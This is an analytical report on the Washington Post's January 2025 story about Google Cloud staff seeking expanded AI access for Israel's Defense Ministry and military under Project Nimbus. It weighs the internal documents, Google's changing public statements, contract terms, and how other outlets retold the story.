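# Google and the Israeli military's access to AI after October 7, 2023: the Washington Post report of January 2025

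## Project Nimbus and the AI services involved

According to internal documents, employees in Google's cloud division worked from the first weeks of the Gaza war to give Israel's military more access to the company's AI. The reporter Gerrit De Vynck described the documents in *Google rushed to sell AI tools to Israel’s military after Hamas attack*, published in The Washington Post on January 21, 2025. The war began after Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. The report was news because Google had been telling the public that Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel's government, was not aimed at sensitive military work, and had fired more than 50 employees after protests against the contract.

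### The contract

A cloud provider rents out computing power and storage in its data centers. Customers run their programs and keep their data there, and connect over a network, instead of buying and running their own machines. The provider also sells ready-made software, including AI models, that customers would otherwise have to build. The industry calls a program or task, together with its data, a "workload". Google Cloud, Google's cloud division, competes mainly with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure.

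Project Nimbus is the Israeli government's program for moving its computing to cloud providers. According to *Nimbus Tender*, by Israel's Government Procurement Administration, the project began in early 2019 and has five layers. The first is the cloud service, which Google and Amazon supply. The others cover government cloud policy, help with moving systems to the cloud, cost control, and a marketplace where ministries can buy other companies' software on the two platforms.

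In April 2021 the Finance Ministry chose Google and AWS over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, according to Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021). The government announced the signed deal on May 24. Teitelbaum (2021) reported in *AWS and Google set to generate 3,000 new jobs* that officials expected to start moving data about two months later, and that having two providers meant there would be no single centralized system.

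Nearly every account of Nimbus values it at $1.2 billion, but early reports disagree about what that sum measures. Solomon's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services* gives it as the size of the tender, 4 billion shekels. Reuters described the same 4 billion as the initial investment in local cloud sites, and Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* also gave it as the estimated cost of setting up those sites. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what Israel will spend over the life of the contract, and it doesn't show the military's share.

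Daniels (2021), then Google Cloud's vice president for the public sector, wrote in *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* that the Nimbus contract would initially run for seven years and that Israel could extend it to as many as 23 years in total. Daniels added that the contract would serve all government entities, including ministries, authorities and government-owned companies, and that universities, health maintenance organizations and municipalities could use it too. IUCC, which arranges cloud purchases for academic research in Israel, has signed Nimbus agreements for both Google's and Amazon's services.

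For many public bodies, Nimbus is close to compulsory. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* drew on a 63-page Israeli procurement document listing organisations that must buy any cloud services from one of the two companies. To use another supplier, they must ask two government committees for an exemption. The list includes the Bank of Israel, the Israel Airports Authority and two state-owned arms makers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael. A research laboratory and a missile manufacturer can therefore buy under the same framework, so being a Nimbus customer is very weak evidence of how an organisation uses the service.

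Both companies agreed to set up data centers in Israel so that government data would stay inside the country under strict security rules. Daniels described Google's Israeli site as open to private companies as well as the state, like any other "region", Google's word for a group of data centers in one area.

Israeli officials said publicly from the start that Project Nimbus would serve the military. The Finance Ministry's 2021 announcement, which The Intercept quotes, promised a cloud for the government, "the defense establishment and others". Reuters wrote that the project would serve the public sector and the military, and Globes named the Israel Defense Forces among the bodies whose computing would move. Google's own announcement mentioned healthcare, transportation and education but not the military. The Post's 2025 report added evidence that Google staff had pressed for wider military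 access to AI during a war.

### The ministry and the military

Two Israeli customers appear in the Post's documents, the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and press coverage often treats them as one. The Ministry of Defense is a civilian government department that handles the defense budget and buys equipment, much of it for the armed forces. The IDF is the armed forces, and it answers to the elected government through the defense minister. Israel's Government Procurement Administration lists the two as separate partners in Nimbus, and The Intercept reports that both are customers.

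In the documents, the requests from late 2023 came from the Defense Ministry, and those from 2024 were for the IDF. The ministry could have wanted the additional computing for its own offices or for the forces it supplies.

Col. Racheli Dembinsky, the IDF's top information technology officer, said in a 2024 presentation that the war had strained the military's servers and made it rely more on outside vendors (Fortune, 2025). While she described how AI had helped operations in Gaza, the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and AWS appeared on a screen behind her. Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender, so Nimbus is only one of the routes by which American cloud services reach the Israeli military. The slide is fairly good evidence that the IDF used all three companies, but it doesn't show what each one did.

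### What Vertex AI and Gemini do

In 2023, the Defense Ministry wanted more access to Vertex AI, which the Post calls Vertex, a set of tools for training and running AI models with a customer's own data. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex AI*, customers can train a model on tables or images without writing code, run their own training code on rented machines, or adapt a ready-made model from a catalogue. Google has since incorporated Vertex AI into a successor, which Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026) introduced in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*.

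Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose models, which customers can use through Vertex AI, among other services. The models accept text, images, audio and video, so one model can do work that used to need several specialised ones.

Take a city housing office that has years of recorded phone calls from tenants and boxes of scanned letters about repairs. Nobody has time to listen to the calls again. The office could proceed like this:

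1. It copies the recordings and scans into Google's storage.
2. It sends each recording to Gemini with an instruction to write out what the callers said. Gemini can also translate or summarize speech, and recent versions accept about 8.4 hours of audio in one go, according to Google Cloud's *Audio understanding (speech only)*.
3. It has the model sort the letters by type and pull out names, dates and addresses. Google teaches this very combination, classifying documents and extracting details from them, in a training exercise for developers.
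4. It makes the whole collection searchable by meaning. A further model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search tool converts a question into numbers as well, and returns the passages whose lists lie closest.
5. A member of staff types "damp in the stairwell" and gets every call and letter on the subject, including those where the tenant wrote "mould by the stairs".

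An intelligence analyst can follow the same steps with intercepted calls and captured papers instead of tenants' calls and letters. The analyst doesn't need a special military version of the software to find everyone who mentioned a certain building, because the search works the same way as the housing officer's search for everyone who complained about it.

The Israeli military has used a commercial cloud in this way, though the known case involves Microsoft. According to an Associated Press investigation that Fortune summarized in 2025, the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, and could then cross-check the results against its own AI-enabled targeting systems. This is not evidence about Google, but it shows that the office example carries over to intelligence work in practice.

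Some uses fall between civilian administration and targeting. A senior IDF official told The Washington Post that the military had tested generative AI from several companies, partly to scan audio, video and text from its own systems for an audit of its operations before the October 7 attack. Such an audit is military work, probably on very sensitive material, but does not involve selecting targets. Someone who knew only that the IDF was feeding recordings to a model could not tell the audit from surveillance.

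Image models raise the same problem. A customer that trains one on Vertex AI supplies the photographs and labels, and so decides what the model learns to find, such as diseased crops or armored vehicles.

### How a customer gets more access

The Post wrote of requests for "increased access", a loose phrase that could cover several quite different things at a cloud company.

The simplest form of extra access is a bigger quota. Google Cloud limits how much of each resource a customer's project may use, partly to keep one heavy user from crowding out the rest. When a program exceeds its limit, Google's system blocks it and the task usually fails. Under the limits Google published in October 2025, a project could send 30,000 ordinary prediction requests a minute in each region. The default limit for training on Nvidia's H100 chips, which developers use to train large models, was zero in every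 region that offered them, so customers had to request a quota before they could use any. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Increase quota for gemini-2.5-flash*, Google may approve a request automatically or send it for manual review.

Access can also mean permission to use a product that Google has not opened to everyone. In the summer of 2023, Google Cloud restricted the image generation and editing functions of its Imagen model, and customers had to apply to use them. That December, it released MedLM, a group of healthcare models, only to American customers on an approved list, according to Google's *Gemini API and more new AI tools for developers and enterprises*. Google Cloud limits features at an even earlier stage to a closed group of testers who sign up in advance and accept a confidentiality agreement.

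Customers often have to go through Google staff to get extra access. Under the current rules for Gemini, a customer that wants to send more audio or documents per minute than the limit allows has to contact its account team, according to Google Cloud. Customers can also reserve a guaranteed amount of capacity, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list "pending review", "approved" and "declined" among the possible statuses of an order. Google Cloud's *Dataproc Preview access request*, which is for a separate data-processing service, has fields for the name of the customer's contact at Google and the intended use.

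Most of these examples date from after 2023 or involve related products, so they cannot establish what form the ministry's request took, but they help in judging how unusual it was. Account staff routinely escalate customers' requests, so a document in which an employee does so is weak evidence of special treatment. However, a request that needs a human decision gives the company a chance to ask what the customer wants the service for, which it doesn't get when a customer signs up and works within the default limits.

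The Washington Post reported that in 2023 the Defense Ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex, which suggests that it was already a user, but the report did not specify what kind of access the ministry sought. A year later, the Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) described the request as one for "more AI capacity", which sounds like a larger quota or more machines. However, this is a passing paraphrase in an article about something else, so the word "capacity" is weak evidence of what the ministry requested.

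The ministry's request concerned AI services older than Gemini, unless Google gave the ministry access before the public launch, which nobody has reported. An employee was already thanking a colleague for help with the request by mid-November 2023, but Gemini only reached Vertex AI customers on December 13, in preview, as Gokturk (2023) announced in *Gemini, Google’s most capable model, is now available on Vertex AI*. According to Google Cloud's record of releases, the services available that autumn were the PaLM 2 language models, a speech model called Chirp, Imagen, and a catalogue of open models that included tools for translation and for detecting objects in pictures. Gemini first appears in the Post's documents in a November 2024 request for the IDF.

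## What the Washington Post's documents show

The documents described in De Vynck's article date from the weeks after October 7, 2023 to late November 2024. The Post did not say how many it had or publish them, so outsiders know them only from De Vynck's descriptions. The documents concern projects inside Google's cloud division and mostly record employees asking colleagues for something on behalf of an Israeli customer.

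| Date | Who acted | For whom | What they wanted | Does the article show that Google granted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks after October 7, 2023 | A Google Cloud employee, escalating the customer's requests | Defense Ministry | More access to Vertex | No |
| No date given, apparently fall 2023 | A Google employee, warning that the customer would turn to Amazon | "The military", in the Post's words | Faster access | No |
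| Mid-November 2023 | The same employee, thanking a co-worker | Defense Ministry | Nothing new: the thanks were for help with the ministry's request | It hints at this |
| Spring and summer 2024 | Google employees | IDF | "Additional" access to AI technology | No |
| Late November 2024 | A Google employee | IDF | Gemini, for an assistant to process documents and audio | No |

### The requests

In 2023 the ministry urgently asked Google for more access to Vertex. The employee escalated its requests, which in a company this size usually means taking them to someone who can approve them. The Washington Post did not say how senior the employee was or who received the requests.

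The warning about Amazon was plausible because the ministry could have moved work to Amazon, the other Nimbus supplier, without leaving the contract. Amazon was also competing aggressively with Microsoft to become the army's main provider, according to sources at the cloud companies cited in *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, an August 2024 investigation by the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call that Responsible Statecraft reposted. Col. Avi Dadon, who ran the Defense Ministry's purchasing until 2023, said having the IDF as a customer was the "strongest marketing" a cloud company could get.

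However, employees who look after customers have an obvious reason to mention a competitor when they want colleagues to hurry. De Vynck's article attributes the warning to the employee alone. Someone at the ministry may have first threatened to go to the competitor, or the employee may have guessed that it would.

An employee's note thanking a co-worker for helping to handle the ministry's request is the closest the article comes to showing that the request succeeded. The thanks may have been for effort rather than results, though the note would be slightly odd after a flat refusal.

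The documents from spring and summer 2024 are the vaguest. The Post did not name the product or the purpose, or say whether the IDF had asked for more access or Google's staff had thought of it themselves. The most informative word, "additional", implies that the IDF already had some access to Google's AI.

The documents include a purpose only for the request of late November 2024, when an employee asked for access to Gemini so that the IDF could develop its own AI assistant to handle documents and audio. Such an assistant could serve a personnel office or an intelligence unit, so it remains unclear how the IDF would use it. It is also unclear what "access" meant, because someone with an IDF email address had already asked Google for help with Gemini in July 2024, according to documents that The Washington Post described in 2026. The November request may have been for a newer version, a larger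 quota or a different account.

Wullman's *Like ChatGPT, only secret*, published by the Israeli news site Ynet, reported that the IDF launched its own chatbot, Genie, on its closed internal network in spring 2025. Genie uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. It sounds rather like the assistant in the November request, but that doesn't establish that Genie runs on Gemini, because many organisations were building chatbots of this type at the time, with models from many suppliers.

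### The headline and the retellings

According to the Post's headline, Google "rushed to sell" AI tools to Israel's military. "Rushed" fits the events of 2023 fairly well, since the ministry was in a hurry and an employee urged colleagues to hurry too. "Sell" fits the worry about losing business to Amazon, although the ministry was already a customer and wanted more of a service it was using. The headline is less precise about who was involved, because "Google" refers to employees whose number and rank the Post did not give, and "Israel's military" refers, in 2023, to a civilian ministry that buys for the military.

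The subheading went further, stating that the company "fulfilled requests from Israel's military". No document in the article records an approval. The support for "fulfilled" is indirect: the thanks in November 2023, the word "additional" in 2024, and a year of continued requests, which would be strange if Google had turned them all down. Google therefore probably granted at least some of them. The Gemini request is the hardest to judge because it is the last in the series, so no later document shows whether Google granted it.

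De Vynck may have seen approvals that did not make it into the article. But when The Washington Post summarized its report a year later, it wrote that employees "rushed to provide" greater access, and that one had warned colleagues about what might happen if the requests "were not approved". In this summary, the Post kept closer to the documents and did not say whether Google approved anything.

Other outlets reported the documents less carefully. Ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* reported that the Defense Ministry itself had warned Google it would go to Amazon, when an employee had made that argument internally. The article also said that Google "granted access" and that the assistant was "presumably for operational purposes". It attributed an account of Habsora, the IDF's system for generating bombing targets, to the documents, but the Post's passage on Habsora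 was background from an earlier investigation.

No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by tech workers and others against Nimbus, wrote in *On Washington Post’s reporting that Google rushed to sell the Israeli military* (2025) that Google "executives" pushed feverishly to supply the technology, but the Post mentioned only employees. The difference matters because a decision by executives would be company policy, while an account manager who chases a request may just be doing the job. The campaign also quoted "directly aided combat applications" as the Israeli government's own words about Google's cloud. The phrase is De Vynck's paraphrase of what one official had "suggested" about Nimbus, a contract Google shares with Amazon.

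*Google reportedly worked directly with Israel's military on AI tools*, Del Valle's article for The Verge, replaced the Defense Ministry with the IDF throughout its account of the events of 2023. The Post's wording made this mistake easy, because its headline named the military and, in a passage about the ministry, its sentence about Amazon described "the military" as threatening to leave.

The version furthest from the original is an AI-generated summary in a database of harmful events involving AI, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *Google and Microsoft Provide AI Tools to Israeli Military in Gaza Conflict* (2025) describes the two companies as supplying services for "intelligence, surveillance and targeting". The Post did not report that Google supplied anything for targeting. The summary also merges the two companies into one sentence, so readers can't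 tell which uses belong to which. It mentions GPT-4, for example, which is made by OpenAI, not Google.

Some outlets stayed closer to the Post's report. JNS's *Google reportedly ‘rushed’ artificial intelligence to Israel after Hamas attack* correctly attributed the warning to the Google staffer and repeated the Post's caveat that the documents do not indicate how the military used the tools. Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools* also distinguished the employee from the ministry, but its headline went further than its text, and it wrongly said that managers had sent an email they had received from employees.

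### How far to trust the documents

Google, Amazon and the IDF all declined to comment on the Post's article. None of them called the documents false, which is some evidence, though weak, that they are authentic, since a company that could show a damaging document to be a forgery would normally do so. A bigger concern is that the documents may have been selected to leave out relevant material. The Post did not identify who supplied them, and that person could have omitted replies in which a manager refused access or asked what the ministry wanted it for. De Vynck could describe only what the Post had obtained. Requests may appear without answers because Google kept few records of its answers, or because nobody passed them on.

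The article disclosed that Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, owns the Post. The story therefore embarrassed a rival of the company that made him rich, but it's hard to make a stronger case for bias than that. The article also reported that Amazon works for Israel under the same contract, and that the customer saw Amazon as an alternative to Google (or that a Google employee believed so). Neither is flattering to Amazon for readers who object to the work.

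De Vynck left out the +972 investigation, which had reported five months earlier that Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate kept surveillance data about Gaza on Amazon's servers. Someone who read only the Post's article would think Google was the more involved of the two, although the public evidence about Amazon was more specific at that point. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the article was about documents from inside Google. There is no sign that Bezos had any part in it.

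### Evidence from other sources

Nine months before the Post's article, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a different Google document, a draft contract dated March 27, 2024, under which Google would bill the ministry more than $1 million for consulting. The ministry already had its own "landing zone" in Google Cloud, a secure entry point through which it could store data, run programs and reach AI services. It wanted to open this to "multiple units and sub-units", and Google's consultants would help with design, security and automation. This work, labeled "phase 2" in the draft, was estimated to start on April 14 and last a year.

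Neither side had signed the copy that TIME saw, but a Google employee had asked in a comment on it the same day for a version ready to sign, explaining that the signatures would be "completed offline as it's an Israel/Nimbus deal". The draft also gave the ministry 15% off the consulting fees because of the "Nimbus framework". The parties were probably close to agreement, since an employee doesn't usually ask for a signing copy of a deal that is still in doubt, but whether they signed is not public.

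TIME's draft is stronger than the Post's documents in one respect, because it concerns a specific piece of work, with a price and a start date, and TIME quoted it at length. It establishes that the Defense Ministry was a Google Cloud customer in its own right, which according to TIME no published contract had shown before. It also fits the Post's account of requests for the IDF in spring and summer 2024, because a ministry that is opening its cloud to more units will soon need more cloud services.

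TIME's draft adds little about AI, though. "Automation" in a landing zone generally means scripts that set up accounts, permissions and networks for each new unit. A unit could then use Vertex through such an account, or just store its files there. The draft did not specify any military application, and TIME found no evidence that the IDF used Google Cloud for targeting. The "units" may not have been military, since a large ministry has units of its own.

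Col. Racheli Dembinsky, who commands the unit that provides computing for the whole Israeli army, gave the best explanation for the urgency of late 2023 in her presentation with the three companies' logos. She spoke on July 10, 2024 to about 100 people at "IT for IDF", a conference near Tel Aviv, and +972 and Local Call obtained a recording. According to Responsible Statecraft, the army ran an "operational cloud" on its own servers, with applications for marking bombing targets and watching live drone footage. When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, so many soldiers joined the system that it became overloaded. The army switched on its spare servers and set up another data center, but that was still not enough, so it decided to "go outside, to the civilian world".

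This closely matches the Post's dates. The overload began in late October, and by mid-November Google employees were dealing with an urgent request from the ministry. A server shortage alone would not explain a request for Vertex, but Dembinsky called AI the "most important" advantage of the commercial clouds. She did not say which services the army had bought or from whom. Only the logos, the dates and the conference's list of sponsors therefore connect her account to Google. The list briefly included Google before the organizers removed its logo.

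The senior IDF official who told The Washington Post in the summer of 2024 about the tests of generative AI also gave few specifics. Speaking anonymously, the official described heavy investment in cloud technology and hardware, often in partnership with American companies. The tests make the later request for Gemini unsurprising, since an army already trying several companies' models would naturally want Google's too. But the official did not confirm that Google was among the firms or that the tests led to regular use.

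Gaby Portnoy, the director general of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, came closest to connecting Nimbus with combat. At a conference in early 2024, he said that "phenomenal things" had happened during the fighting because of the "Nimbus public cloud", and that they played a significant part in the victory. He declined to elaborate. The Post took the quotation from People and Computers, the Israeli outlet that hosted the conference.

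Portnoy was in a position to know, and his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that Nimbus served only civilian offices. But it doesn't distinguish Google's role from Amazon's. De Vynck reasonably read the remark as suggesting direct help to combat applications, though "during the fighting" could also cover non-weapons work, such as logistics or keeping government websites running while many workers were away on reserve duty.

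The evidence about the military's use of Microsoft's systems is better than the evidence about Google's. For *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) obtained internal data on that use and interviewed an Israeli intelligence officer who worked with the systems. In March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the October 7 attack. By July 2024 it was storing more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers, about twice as much as before. There are no such figures for Google, and no user has described the work. The Post's documents record requests, and a customer may use much less capacity than it requests.

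### Habsora

Much of the concern about Google's tools is about whether they helped the IDF choose whom and what to bomb. De Vynck's article mentioned Habsora, a system also called the Gospel, in connection with this question. Dwoskin (2024) had described the system for the Post three weeks earlier in *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*.

According to the NZ Herald's version of that investigation, Habsora combines the predictions of hundreds of algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for signs of military activity. One looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging around a buried rocket. The system produces coordinates, which an intelligence analyst checks. If they pass, a senior officer adds them to the IDF's list of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find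 about 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

Some officers doubted the results. An internal audit found that some Arabic-processing software misinterpreted important slang, and former commanders complained that reports to senior leaders did not distinguish findings made by people from those made by algorithms. The IDF replied that the tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

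De Vynck wrote that it was unclear whether Habsora or its development had involved commercial cloud services. The extra access that the ministry was requesting from Google after October 7 can't have been what got the system running. Habsora was developed by Israeli military engineers, whose commanders had considered hiring the American data company Palantir but decided to build their own software. The IDF was already using algorithms to find targets in an 11-day war with Hamas in 2021, before Google opened its data center in Israel. On November 2, 2023, about two weeks before the thank-you note, the IDF announced that Habsora had helped it strike 12,000 targets.

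Google's AI could have helped with targeting later, or in a supporting role. The ministry was apparently already using Vertex when it asked for more, and a targeting system depends on a lot of routine work that a commercial service can do, such as transcribing calls. The army told +972 and Local Call that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the companies' clouds. But that does not rule out using commercial AI with them. Col. Assaf Navot, a former army technology official whose company now helps military units adopt the cloud, described in Responsible Statecraft how the army tries to bring the "brain" of the civilian services into its own closed networks.

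A security source told the same reporters that early in the war the army had considered going further, by moving an intelligence system to a public cloud. The source said the system, which had been the basis for many attacks in Gaza, had crashed when it suddenly had 30 times as many users. The source, as quoted, did not name the system or the cloud company, or say whether the move went ahead.

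## How Google described Nimbus, and what the contract papers say

In November 2023, while Google employees were handling the Defense Ministry's urgent request for Vertex, Bloomberg asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Project Nimbus. Pichai called it an RFP (request for proposal) "from Israel's Ministry of Finance", according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. *We don't see it in geopolitical context* (Dixit, 2023) reported the interview on November 21.

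Pichai's answer was accurate, because the Finance Ministry ran the tender, but he named only the buyer, not the users, who included the Defense Ministry and the IDF.

### How the wording changed

Google's spokespeople had been giving a fuller answer since at least August 2022. A spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Worker Claims She Was Forced to Resign After Speaking Out* described "everyday workloads such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education" and said Nimbus was not directed to "highly sensitive or classified workloads", but did not mention the military.

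Jeanette Patell, one of Google's representatives, answered questions about Nimbus on December 13, 2023, at a Canadian parliamentary committee's hearing on social media. According to the House of Commons record, she said she was not "personally familiar" with the contract but repeated the four civilian fields that Google had named publicly. Committee member Matthew Green suggested that the main customer was the military, and that it used AI for surveillance in the occupied Palestinian territories. Patell disagreed and said Nimbus was not "directed at" military workloads that were "highly sensitive or classified" and relevant to weapons or intelligence services. When Green asked whether that meant Israel was not using Google's products for unlawful surveillance, Patell said she could not "speak to the specifics". The testimony is good evidence of Google's official position, but not of how Israel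 used the service.

Google gave TIME nearly the same statement for an article published on April 8, 2024, again naming finance, healthcare, transportation and education. Days later, TIME reported on the draft contract with the Defense Ministry. On April 18, *These mass, illegal firings will not stop us* (Berger, 2024) quoted a Google statement in which the exclusion covered "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads". Michigan Public (2024) quoted the same words the next day.

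Google dropped the civilian ministries from its statement at about the same time. *Internal Google documents reveal concerns about its cloud contract with Israel* (Calma, 2024) quoted an email that Google had sent to The Verge that April, describing the users as ministries that had agreed to follow "our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy". A spokesperson repeated this to Wired in July and to TIME in August, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*.

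| Date | Users, as Google described them | What Google said Nimbus was not directed at |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Agencies with "everyday workloads" in four civilian fields | "Highly sensitive or classified workloads" |
| December 2023 to April 8, 2024 | Ministries "such as" those in the same four fields | "Highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence services |
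| From April 18, 2024 at the latest | Ministries that accept Google's terms | "Highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence services |

Google has not explained the changes. It most likely dropped the list of civilian fields because TIME's discovery that the Defense Ministry was a customer made the list look selective. The sit-ins at Google's offices that month, which brought many more press inquiries, may also have led the company to revise its statement.

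The new exclusion is broader than the one it replaced. In the older version, "highly sensitive or classified" describes the military workloads, so Google was ruling out only secret military work. In the newer version, military workloads are a separate category, limited by the words about weapons and intelligence services, though a hasty reader could easily conclude that Nimbus wasn't for the military at all. An army payroll would be acceptable under both versions. Unclassified maintenance records for missile launchers would probably have been acceptable under the older version but not the newer one. Google therefore strengthened its denial just as evidence of its defense work was coming out.

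### What the statement leaves open

"Directed at" describes a contract's purpose, not what customers do under it. The army could use a cloud to sort intercepted calls even if Google had designed it for ordinary government computing. Google neither denied in these statements that this was happening nor promised to prevent it.

"Relevant to" is just as vague, because the statement doesn't define how close the connection must be. A schedule of fuel deliveries to an air base doesn't mention weapons, but the aircraft can't drop bombs without fuel. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that fighting depends on wider communications and data systems, and that a company supplying those systems to arms makers is arguably implicated in the results, however indirectly. Google could reply that by this reasoning the electricity company is implicated too.

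The statement is literally true on one reading, which Google's internal reports support. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal*, the company expected Nimbus to carry nonclassified workloads from the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. Classified workloads would go to a separate contract, code-named Natrolite. If Israel kept to that division, a spokesperson could truthfully say that Nimbus was not directed at classified military work.

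This defense has some gaps. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement in Natrolite, so it may be doing the excluded work under another contract, or it may have no part in Natrolite. Shin Bet is an intelligence service, so almost anything it runs on Google's computers is relevant to one. Because Shin Bet is not part of the military, Google's statement can still be true of those workloads, but only if none of them is highly sensitive.

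"Unclassified" work can still be related to weapons. The missile maker Rafael announced in June 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" computing to Amazon's cloud, The Intercept reported.

Google also agreed to set up a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive state information they could not share with the rest of the company. The team would train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills for specific threats. According to one internal report, Google Cloud had no such arrangement with any other country. The team doesn't contradict Google's public statement, because it may exist mainly to protect the data centers from attack, and receiving secret warnings is different from hosting secret military systems. But few readers of the statement would have guessed that the contract involved such close work with the security agencies.

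The statement is misleading as an answer to the question people were asking, whether Israel's military relied on Google. Someone who heard about finance, healthcare, transportation and education would suppose that the military was at most a minor customer, but Google's own forecasts were very different.

### The Defense Ministry's share

The New York Times obtained documents prepared for Google's executives and reported on them in December 2024. According to Deccan Herald's republished version, *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, Google expected $1.26 billion in revenue from Nimbus over seven years. The Defense Ministry was to provide $525 million (about 42%) and the rest of the central government $208 million (about 17%). That leaves $527 million (about 42%) from all other customers, including local governments and some healthcare providers.

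Google therefore expected the Defense Ministry to spend two and a half times as much as all the other central ministries combined. This makes Patell's answer to Green look wrong, at least about the military. But Green had asked about the military and surveillance in the same sentence, and Patell may have been rejecting the part about surveillance. It is also quite possible that Patell had never seen the forecast.

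These are estimates from before the war, and nobody has published what the ministry spent. The forecast is strong evidence that Google regarded the ministry as its most important Nimbus customer. It provides almost no evidence about weapons, because a large bill could also come from routine work, such as storing decades of personnel files.

Google alone expected slightly more revenue from Nimbus than the $1.2 billion usually given for both companies together. The internal assessment obtained by The Intercept put the Israeli data center's potential revenue at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private companies such as the drugmaker Teva.

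### The warnings of 2021

Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the risks of Nimbus in January 2021, about three months before the company won the tender. They warned that customers could use Google Cloud for "the facilitation of human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and that this could damage Google's reputation.

They also warned that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services. The company could not restrict what the Defense Ministry or Shin Bet chose to move to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the law applying to them, and Israeli courts would have exclusive jurisdiction. Under the bidding process, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had to approve the proposal personally and accept these risks.

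Some of this limited visibility is normal in the industry. Customers pay for privacy, and a bank would not rent computers from a company that read its files. In Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*, Amazon said that it has no "visibility into their workloads" either. But Google's staff singled out the limits in this contract as a risk, which they would have had little reason to do if the terms were ordinary. Employees also told TIME in 2024 that Google had little ability to monitor what its cloud customers did, especially when those customers were sovereign states.

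Google's limited view of how customers use its service may explain why its spokespeople kept to the word "directed". A company in that position can describe what it intended when it signed the contract, but it can't honestly rule out a particular use.

Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), Google's main human rights consultancy, made three recommendations before the deal. Deccan Herald reported them as follows:

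1. Google should not sell AI and machine learning tools to Israel's military and other sensitive customers.
2. It should carry out due diligence to make sure that customers were using the services as intended.
3. It should make the AI Principles part of the contract, so that Israel would be bound not to use Nimbus for weapons, surveillance or harming people.

Google had withheld such tools from sensitive customers in other countries, according to the documents, but not in Israel. In the fall of 2023, the Defense Ministry was asking for more of what BSR had advised Google not to sell it. The Israeli government did not add the AI Principles to the contract. It is not publicly known whether Google carried out the due diligence.

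BSR's third recommendation would have covered a case that Google's public promises left out. Anna Kowalczyk, a Google spokesperson, told The Intercept in 2024 that the company would not "design or deploy" AI applications as weapons or for mass surveillance. That promise applies to Google's own conduct. A customer that trains its own model on Vertex AI also designs and deploys that model, so only a rule in the contract could have bound the customer.

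The public statement also didn't mention the West Bank, the only place named in the 2021 assessment. The Settlement Division, which works to expand Israeli settlements there, must buy its cloud services through Nimbus. Its records are presumably neither classified nor military, so Google could still face the risk tied to the West Bank even if it kept every weapons system off its cloud.

### Which terms apply

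In April 2024, Google's descriptions of Nimbus began to shift in emphasis from who the customers were to the rules they had accepted. Google Cloud's standard terms ban uses that violate other people's legal rights or can cause death or serious injury. If those terms fully applied to the Israeli military, running many targeting systems on Google Cloud would seem to violate them.

Google's description differs from the 63-page Israeli contract document that The Intercept examined, an overview of Nimbus. According to the overview, Israel had "adjusted" the two companies' service agreements, and these Adjusted Terms of Service were "the only terms that shall apply". The government could also make "any use of any service" in the supplier's catalog.

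A second document covers the marketplace for other companies' software. It bars "permitted use" rules and any limit on the type of system that customers may move there, including "vital systems of high sensitivity level". The products Google offers to Nimbus customers include Foundry, a Palantir data analysis tool that armed forces in the United States and Britain use. The marketplace rules do not necessarily apply to Google's own products, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that Nimbus wasn't meant for highly sensitive work.

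On December 10, 2020, Edward du Boulay, a Google lawyer, wrote to executives that if Google won Nimbus, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Du Boulay warned that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the rules on permitted use.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, nonetheless told employees on October 30, 2024 that everything on the company's public cloud was subject to its Acceptable Use Policy and Terms of Service. An employee had asked how Google made sure its work on Nimbus was consistent with the AI Principles. Those are a separate set of rules, and Walker did not mention that Israel had left them out of the contract. He also said Nimbus was not designed for "specific military classified sensitive information", a looser version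 of the press office's wording.

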